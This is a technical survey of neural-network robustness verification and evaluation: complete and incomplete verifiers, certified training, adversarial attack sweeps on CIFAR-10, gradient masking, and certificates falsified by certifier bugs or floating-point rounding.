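Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" all hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can evaluate this clause:

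y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. The sum can equal the number of clauses exactly when all the clauses can hold at once. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

The construction also has to exclude input values strictly between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the paper doesn't do this, because x = 0.5 passes its test. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero fixes the problem. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only at those two values.

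### Interval and linear bounds on the running example

Incomplete verifiers avoid the search by computing a range that is certain to contain the output. Interval propagation, the simplest method, tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. In the running example, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5, suppose x lies within r of 3, where r is at most 2. The first neuron's output is then between 3 − r and 3 + r, and the second's is between 2 − r and 2 + r. The lowest score these ranges allow is

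(3 − r) − (2 + r) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 2r

which is positive only for r below 0.25. The certified radius is therefore 0.25, a tenth of the true 2.5. The bound combines the first neuron's lowest value, which occurs at x = 3 − r, with the second neuron's highest, which occurs at x = 3 + r. No single x produces both, but the intervals contain no record that the two neurons share an input.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that record by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. At r = 2.5, x runs from 0.5 to 5.5. The first neuron is active throughout, so its output is exactly x. The second neuron receives x − 1, which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so it can switch. Because its output lowers the score, CROWN needs an upper bound on it, and uses the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. That line is 0.9(x − 0.5), which gives

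s(x) ≥ x − 0.9(x − 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.1x − 0.05

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0.5 and positive everywhere else in the range, so CROWN certifies the full robustness radius of 2.5. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing the neurons with lines one layer at a time, until the bound is a linear function of the input.

### What single-neuron bounds miss

The running example is easy for CROWN because only one neuron can switch. When two can switch, the lines can leave a gap between CROWN's bound and the true maximum. For example, if z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1, the largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is 2.

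Each neuron's input u ranges from −2 to 2. The smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over this range is a triangle whose upper edge is the line (u + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both inputs and both true outputs are 1, but the triangles allow outputs of 1.5. The upper bound on the sum is therefore 3. Choosing different lines can't reduce this bound, because no convex shape for a single neuron can be smaller than the triangle.

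Salman and colleagues showed in their 2019 paper on the convex relaxation barrier that the triangle relaxation is the best that a family of methods, including CROWN, can achieve. Even solving the triangle relaxation exactly left most of the gap between certificates and attacks. A verifier that needs a tighter bound has to split the problem into cases or consider several neurons together.

### Branch and bound

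Branch and bound first bounds the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, it divides the problem in two and bounds each part separately. It discards any part it can prove safe and keeps dividing the rest. In the example with z₁ and z₂, splitting on whether each neuron is active gives four cases. The network is linear in each of them, and the largest sum is 2, so the gap disappears.

With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier avoid nearly all of them. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across all 41 proofs of property 1. After it had fixed about a tenth of the neurons in a branch, the rest often had only one possible state.

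α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier today, combines branch and bound with CROWN. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible. The β part feeds each split back into the bounds, so that fixing one neuron also tightens the bounds on others. Both run on graphics cards. For networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, a verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons.

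### Tighter relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations bound neurons jointly. A ReLU with input u and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and z(z − u) = 0. The last condition contains products, which linear bounds cannot express. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network. It requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, because the matrix of the actual products never has any. In the two-neuron example, this lowers the bound from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

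The solution that reaches 2.41 assigns about −0.21 to the product of z₁ − u₁ and z₂ − u₂, which is impossible because neither factor can be negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires such products to be non-negative, which excludes this solution and lowers the bound further.

In August 2026, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested this relaxation in *(DNN)²* on very small networks with random weights, typically with two inputs and a few layers of neurons. The relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two instances, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds got looser as the networks grew.

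The semidefinite relaxation is hard to compute because the number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons. A standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues replaced the large matrix with the product of two thin ones, which made the solving time grow much more slowly. Their solver can stop at a suboptimal solution, so its bound is valid only after a further check, which still requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original. They also leave open whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks. For now, branch and bound with looser but much faster bounds is the practical choice.

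### How far verifiers reach now

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on a shared set of networks and properties. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

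ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, but its 186 queries now have a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex needed an average of more than two and a half hours for each of its proofs of property 1. Other entries are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
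| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

α,β-CROWN came first in the main track. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck was a close second with 3,108, and PyRAT was third in the overall score. Two researchers had produced Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These totals combine all the benchmarks, so they don't show that verifiers can handle most questions about a network as large as VGG-16.

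The competition also gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then tries CROWN with and without optimized slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of that difference arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and entered only 17 of the benchmarks.

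### Training networks that are easy to verify

How easily a network can be verified depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. Another formula for the running example, from the discussion of LipNeXt, is

s(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 0.5

If x is within 2.4 of 3, the inner neuron's input lies between −4.4 and 0.4, and its output between 0 and 0.4. The outer neuron's output is then between 0.6 and 1, so the score is at least 0.1. Interval propagation now certifies every radius below 2.5, ten times the previous limit, because this version doesn't subtract one neuron from another.

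Certified training searches for weights with this property. Its simplest form draws a box of radius ε around each training image, propagates the box through the network as intervals, and penalizes the worst class scores the final intervals allow. Training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, usually gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimize.

The penalty also lowers accuracy. Interval propagation treats the neurons in a layer as if they could all take their most harmful values at once, so any feature that depends on neurons cancelling each other looks fragile even when it is robust. Training then shrinks or removes such features, which leaves the network less able to tell similar classes apart. Recent methods soften the penalty by mixing the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples. The mixed loss is no longer a proven bound on the worst case,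 so the guarantee comes from running a complete verifier after training.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare such methods on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Their own method, AD-CERT, trains a network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" while keeping its intervals narrow:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
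|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | about 0% |
| Interval training alone | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The teacher's certified accuracy of zero is an estimate from ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. A standard set of attacks failed on 41.99% of test images, so the teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 42%. For the AD-CERT network, the same attacks failed on 36.69%, less than a percentage point above its certified accuracy. Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, but it produced a network whose robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

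SortNet has the highest certified figure in this comparison. It comes from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) and is a 1-Lipschitz network for the l-infinity norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also ranks Lipschitz-based methods first at this radius, but at 2/255 AD-CERT leads SortNet, 65.08% to 56.94%.

For ReLU networks, years of work on new training losses have improved on plain interval training by about half a point at 8/255. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Every method did worse when they tuned on separate validation images, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

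Networks trained for verification can still take a long time to verify. One of the 2026 competition benchmarks uses six such networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 5% of 60,000 queries about them, and 14% of those about the worst network.

Similar training also works for controllers, which resemble ACAS Xu more than image classifiers do. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues propagate whole sets of perturbed inputs during training and penalize the size of the output set. Verifiers could prove the resulting controllers safe for input perturbations up to nine times as large as for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning.

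## Attack-strength sweeps on CIFAR-10 classifiers

Verifiers can rarely determine whether large networks trained only to resist attacks are robust, so researchers estimate their robustness by attacking them. An attack-strength sweep repeats the attack at increasing perturbation sizes and records the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly. The sweeps in this section perturb the input image, while similar sweeps on language models perturb internal activations.

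### Reading the curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the true curve at perturbation size ε as the share of test images whose robustness radius, the distance to the nearest misclassified version, is more than ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises, and the drop between two sizes is the share of images whose radius lies between them. It reaches zero at the largest radius in the test set. The area under it is the average radius, counting misclassified images as zero.

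The RobustBench leaderboard reports the accuracy of each of its CIFAR-10 models at two attack strengths, zero and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. An undefended network scores 94.78% at zero and 0.0% at 8/255, so every image it classifies correctly can be misclassified after a perturbation within that radius. The best robust network falls from 93.68% to 73.71%, so the same is true of at least 19.97% of all the test images.

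The true curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size must eventually reach zero, unless the network gives every possible image the same label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity perturbation of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, and CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in ten classes, so robust accuracy is at most 10%. A perturbation of 1 can turn any image into any other, which reduces robust accuracy to zero, with the same exception. Carlini (2018) uses this to test the attack, which should reduce accuracy to 0% when perturbation size is unlimited. If the measured curve levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial perturbations that exist.

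Comparing two networks at one perturbation size doesn't establish which is more robust at other sizes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any two separate sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust throughout one set and the second throughout the other. In practice, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places when Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's standard l2 radius.

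### How the attacks search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the perturbation within a fixed radius that most increases the network's loss. For the l-infinity norm, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step as

δ ← proj(δ + α sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image. The attack starts from a random δ within the radius. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection then clips any change larger than the radius. With a radius of 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel can go from its original value to the limit in four steps.

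PGD can miss errors within the radius, so the share of images that survive is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

PGD has to run again at every radius. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so one run per image gives an estimate of the whole curve. The Carlini–Wagner attack, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes it, minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × max(Z_y − max Z_i, 0)

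where x′ is the altered image, Z_y is the score of the correct class and the inner maximum runs over the other classes. The first term keeps the change small and the second disappears once another class catches up. A binary search sets the constant c. The distance it finds can't be smaller than the true radius, so the resulting curve lies on or above the true one.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four methods in AutoAttack, the standard attack on RobustBench. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and differ in their loss. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The resulting accuracy is lower than under any single attack, but it is still an upper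 bound on the true robust accuracy. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is usually about 1% higher than under AutoAttack.

Even AutoAttack misses some errors. Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks and tested the combinations on 13 models that they had not used to choose them. With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 models in l2 and 10 in l-infinity. Scionis and colleagues compare attacks with the best result from their own pool, so the remaining distance to the true curve is unknown.

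### A flat gradient looks like robustness

In the running example, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5, the slope at x = 3 is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. The decision would therefore appear stable at every perturbation size.

A sweep that evaluates the score at 3 − r and 3 + r for increasing r finds where the prediction flips. At r = 2 both scores are 0.5. At r = 2.25 the lower input gives 0.25, and at r = 2.5 it gives zero, the decision boundary. The sweep works because there are only two directions to try. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, far too many for an exhaustive search.

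The effect on a curve is visible with four inputs, 0.8, 2, 3 and 4, all in the positive class. Their robustness radii are 0.3, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Only the first lies on the slope, so a gradient attack that starts at the inputs themselves can flip only that one:

| Perturbation size | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 75% |
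| 2.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 75% |

The attack curve stays at 75% however far the sweep continues.

PGD's random start helps a little. At x = 3 with a radius of 2.5, PGD draws its starting point uniformly from 0.5 to 5.5. One start in ten lands below 1, where the gradient leads to the boundary, so thirty restarts find the flip about 96% of the time. In an image classifier, the useful part of the region may be so small that random starts almost never land there.

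Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, describes gradient masking, in which networks learn during training to make the gradient point the wrong way near each image without changing anything further out. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual attack no longer finds them.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many published defences owed their apparent robustness to weak attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most defence papers "are quickly shown to be incorrect". They recommended adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because those attacks were tuned against earlier defences.

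*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used adaptive attacks against thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. For most, the researchers read the paper for possible weaknesses, wrote a loss function suited to gradient descent, chose a way to minimize it, and repeated the process using what they had learned.

The 2019 checklist also includes tests that can help evaluators expose a broken attack without designing a new one. Attacks with many steps should do better than attacks with one. The checklist recommends trying at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that sees only the predicted label, and random noise of the same size. An attack that does worse than random noise is not finding the worst case. In the running example, noise spread evenly over a radius of 4 around x = 3 flips the decision in 19% of draws, while the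 gradient attack never does.

Some researchers still evaluate defences without adaptive attacks, gradient-free attacks or random noise. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, whose published evaluation included none of the three. That evaluation reported higher accuracy for Sabre under 100 steps of PGD than under a single gradient step. It also reported 30% accuracy for a rival defence at a radius where the correct figure is above 90%.

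By contrast, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its own CIFAR-10 models, FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two PGD attacks had missed. This is evidence against masking, although an adaptive attack could still find more.

RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's. Three entries add a component to an existing robust network, and the leaderboard also lists the network without it:

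| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to add between 1 and 5 points under AutoAttack, but each modified network was less robust than the original under the best known attack. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the activations around their average, which removes the gradient there, much as the flat stretch does in the running example. The stronger attack replaced this flattening with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Against the neural ODE network, RobustBench also used adversarial images made for the original network.

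### Two networks with the same clean accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues, whose transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds appeared earlier, also swept attack strength on two small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both had ReLU layers 256 neurons wide and were trained for 20 epochs. One used the Muon optimizer and their cap on weight norms, and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW with ordinary weight decay, and had a bound of 7,618.8. Before any attack, both classified about 45% of images correctly.

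The attacks perturbed 2,000 test images at increasing l2 sizes. The accuracy of the network with the low bound fell more gradually than the other network's, and it took larger perturbations to fool it. On clean images, it gave the correct class a lower average probability, but that probability also fell slowly as the perturbations grew, while the other network's fell sharply.

The two bounds use root-mean-square sizes, so converting them to l2 for 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs divides both by about 17.5, which gives 0.87 and 435. A prediction margin of 1 would then certify an l2 radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second. The real difference in robustness is probably much smaller than this factor of 500, because the first network's lower confidence suggests smaller margins and the second network's bound may be far above its true Lipschitz constant.

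The experiment supports the expected link between a low Lipschitz bound and a slowly falling curve, but it compares only one pair of networks. These differ in both optimizer and weight cap, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Newhouse and colleagues don't name their attack, which makes it hard to judge how far the measured curves lie above the true ones.

### The best result and its predicted ceiling

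Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely passed 70% while clean accuracy was close to 100%. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that PGD has just perturbed. They trained WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training images came from generative models, in sets of 5 to 100 million and at seven levels of quality.

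They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. One has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better image quality lowers both B and E.

The formulas suggested that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of training data used. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for a previous record-setter that had 267 million parameters and used the same training compute. A larger run, with 500 million training samples, produced the 73.71% network.

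RobustBench still ranked that network first in April 2026, as did *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks the MeanSparse version as the most robust, but uses its AutoAttack score of 75.28% rather than the 73.10% from the stronger attack. The leaderboard's models date from 2018 to 2024, so the lack of a newer record may be partly due to a lack of new submissions.

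The best certified result mentioned earlier for this radius was SortNet's 40.39%. The 33-point gap is between an upper bound on one network's robust accuracy and a lower bound on another's, so the true difference may be smaller. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 norm of up to 1.74, about four times the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results.

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate their formula to perfect training images and unlimited compute, and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available at the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations.

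The human accuracy figure comes from the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, and later the clean ones. Their accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. An image stayed valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of the three people and GPT-4 labelled it correctly. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

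A classifier shouldn't keep the original label on an image that has become a picture of something else. An ideal classifier's curve would therefore already be below 100% at 8/255, and it would fall further as larger perturbations changed the subject of more images.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is less conclusive than it looks. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% estimates how many attacked images remain recognizable to people. Human accuracy could be lower under an attack designed for humans, and three team members are a very small sample. The other figure is extrapolated from networks at or below about 74%, and is valid only if the formula continues to hold over many orders of magnitude of compute. The invalid images show that the benchmark causes some of the missing accuracy, but the exact ceiling remains uncertain.

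### The curve under random noise

A noise sweep replaces the attack with random perturbations of increasing size and averages accuracy over many draws. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi and colleagues drew 500 noise vectors per image and looked for the largest noise size at which no more than 1% of them changed the classifier's decision.

This curve usually falls at much larger perturbation sizes than the attack curve. By the earlier calculation for linear classifiers, with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, random noise can be about 24 times as long as the smallest successful attack if 1% of draws may flip the decision. If that attack has an l2 length of 0.5, the noise can have length 12, which changes a typical pixel value by about a fifth of the range from black to white.

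The accuracy curves for attacks and noise also end differently. An attack chooses a direction that causes an error, so its curve should reach zero. Very strong noise hides the image, so the network's answer has little to do with the image's content, and accuracy on ten equally common classes levels off near 10%. In the running example at x = 3, Gaussian noise flips 16% of decisions at a standard deviation of 2.5 and 40% at 10. The share approaches 50% but never passes it, while an attack of size 2.5 always succeeds.

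The noise curve may be the more relevant measurement for a camera with a noisy sensor, if the test noise resembles the sensor's. But it provides little information about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one directly.

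## Certified radii that were false or measured the wrong thing

A certificate should rule out the failures that attacks and noise tests miss. Some published certificates failed to do so because of a bug in the certifying program or rounding in its arithmetic. Others were true but covered inputs on which the certified answer was wrong.

### A bug that certified 98% of MNIST

In 2021, Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson published GloRo, a method for training classifiers with large margins, along with a program that certifies the classifiers' predictions. Like LipNeXt's certificate, GloRo's compares the prediction margin with a Lipschitz bound, which the program computes by multiplying the layers' spectral norms. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) present a similar certifier written in Dafny, a programming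 language that checks proofs about programs written in it. They also found three flaws that made GloRo's program certify predictions that weren't robust.

The most damaging flaw affected layers with small weights. To estimate a layer's spectral norm, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10^-9 to the length before dividing. This is harmless unless the weights are so small that the multiplied vector is shorter than about 10^-9. The rescaled vector is then too short and shrinks further at every step, so the program underestimates the norm.

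Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network still computed essentially the same function, but GloRo's Lipschitz bounds became far too small. At an l2 radius of 1.58, the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42%. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

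The same rescaling works on the running example, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 2^16 and multiplying the output weights by 2^16 leaves s unchanged but brings the first layer into the range where the bug occurs. If the computed Lipschitz bound were then 100 times too small, the certified radius at x = 3 would rise from 0.25 to 25, ten times the true radius.

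Another flaw was that, when looking for the strongest rival class, the program discarded every class whose score equalled the top score, including rivals tied with the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the program certified the prediction at any radius, even though the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The third flaw was that extremely small weights made the computed Lipschitz bounds round to zero, so the program again certified predictions at any radius.

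These flaws matter most when someone uses the certifier to check a model from an untrusted source, because whoever supplied the model may have chosen its weights to exploit them. The flaws made almost no difference for an MNIST classifier trained normally with GloRo. GloRo's program certified 95.76% of test images at radius 0.3, and the Dafny program certified 95.74%.

### Why power iteration inflates radii

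GloRo estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which would be unsafe even without the bug. Power iteration measures how much a matrix stretches one vector. That amount can't exceed the spectral norm and is usually slightly below it. The vector turns towards the most-stretched direction at each step but generally never reaches it exactly. If it starts perpendicular to that direction, it may never turn towards it at all. An underestimated norm gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small, and dividing the margin by that bound gives a radius that is too large.

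The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. The program then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking further square roots. For a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose spectral norm is 1, the two methods give:

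| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

If eight layers each had an estimate of 0.990, their product would be 0.92 and the certified radius would be 9% too large. The product bound is often loose enough that the radius would still hold, but it would no longer be proven.

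Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions to avoid rounding. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

### When the network itself rounds

A certifier that uses exact fractions avoids rounding errors in its own calculations, but the deployed network still rounds. Most networks run in a floating-point format such as float32, which keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits) of each number. Certificates usually assume that the network computes exactly.

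In exact arithmetic, the running example's score is 0.5 for every x above 1. But near 33 million, float32 can represent only even numbers, so x − 1 has to be rounded. At x = 33,554,430, it rounds down by one and the score is 1.5. At x = 33,554,432, it rounds up to x, the two neurons cancel, and the score is −0.5. An exact verifier would correctly prove that the ideal network makes the same decision at both inputs, but the float32 network's decision changes between them.

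Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to break robustness certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier, for trained image classifiers. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, found the perturbed image closest to changing the decision, and made tiny random changes to it to try to make the real network give a different answer. They tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network, which differed only in how they computed convolutions. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 25 of 32 images with one fast convolution method and on only 6 with another, so whether a certificate held could depend on the software running the network.

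CROWN, which has looser bounds, certified none of the darkened MNIST images. The slack in those bounds could absorb small rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard could make CROWN give a false certificate only by building a network for the purpose.

Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can also inflate a radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) started from unaltered MNIST test images and found perturbations that only just changed an ordinarily trained network's decision. For 1,531 of 9,671 images, a solver-based verifier wrongly certified that no perturbation of that length could change the decision. Rounding in the measured length of the perturbation may explain some of these failures. In a separate test on random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half the time with ordinary length measurements but only about 5% of the time when the researchers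 rounded the length up.

Rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. They proposed using interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Reporting the lower limit of the radius stopped every attack on the random linear classifiers.

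### A certificate that allows for rounding

Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so they might absorb rounding errors as CROWN did. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the Dafny certifier and its three float32 image classifiers. A search found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

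Murray then modified the networks as a dishonest supplier might. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel the effect, the same kind of cancellation that fails in the running example at large x. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and because biases don't affect Lipschitz bounds, the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly modified Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These counts are minimums because the search can miss adversarial examples.

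A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds separate allowances for rounding. For each rival class, the certificate requires

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where m is the score gap that the floating-point network computes at x, ε is the radius and L bounds how fast the exact gap can change. E₁ covers the difference between the computed and exact gaps at x. Lε covers the change in the exact gap between x and any input within ε. E₂ covers the difference between the exact and computed gaps at that second input.

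The allowances come from a layer-by-layer calculation. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its activations. The calculation also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

An optional refinement runs the network again in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and uses the results to tighten the allowances. The table gives certified robust accuracy in float32. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

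| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

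The correction is small except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half of the certified accuracy. Murray attributes the larger loss to the length of the input vectors. Rounding errors grow with this length, which is about 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. On average, the two rounding allowances on CIFAR-10 slightly exceed Lε, the allowance for the perturbation. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than a point.

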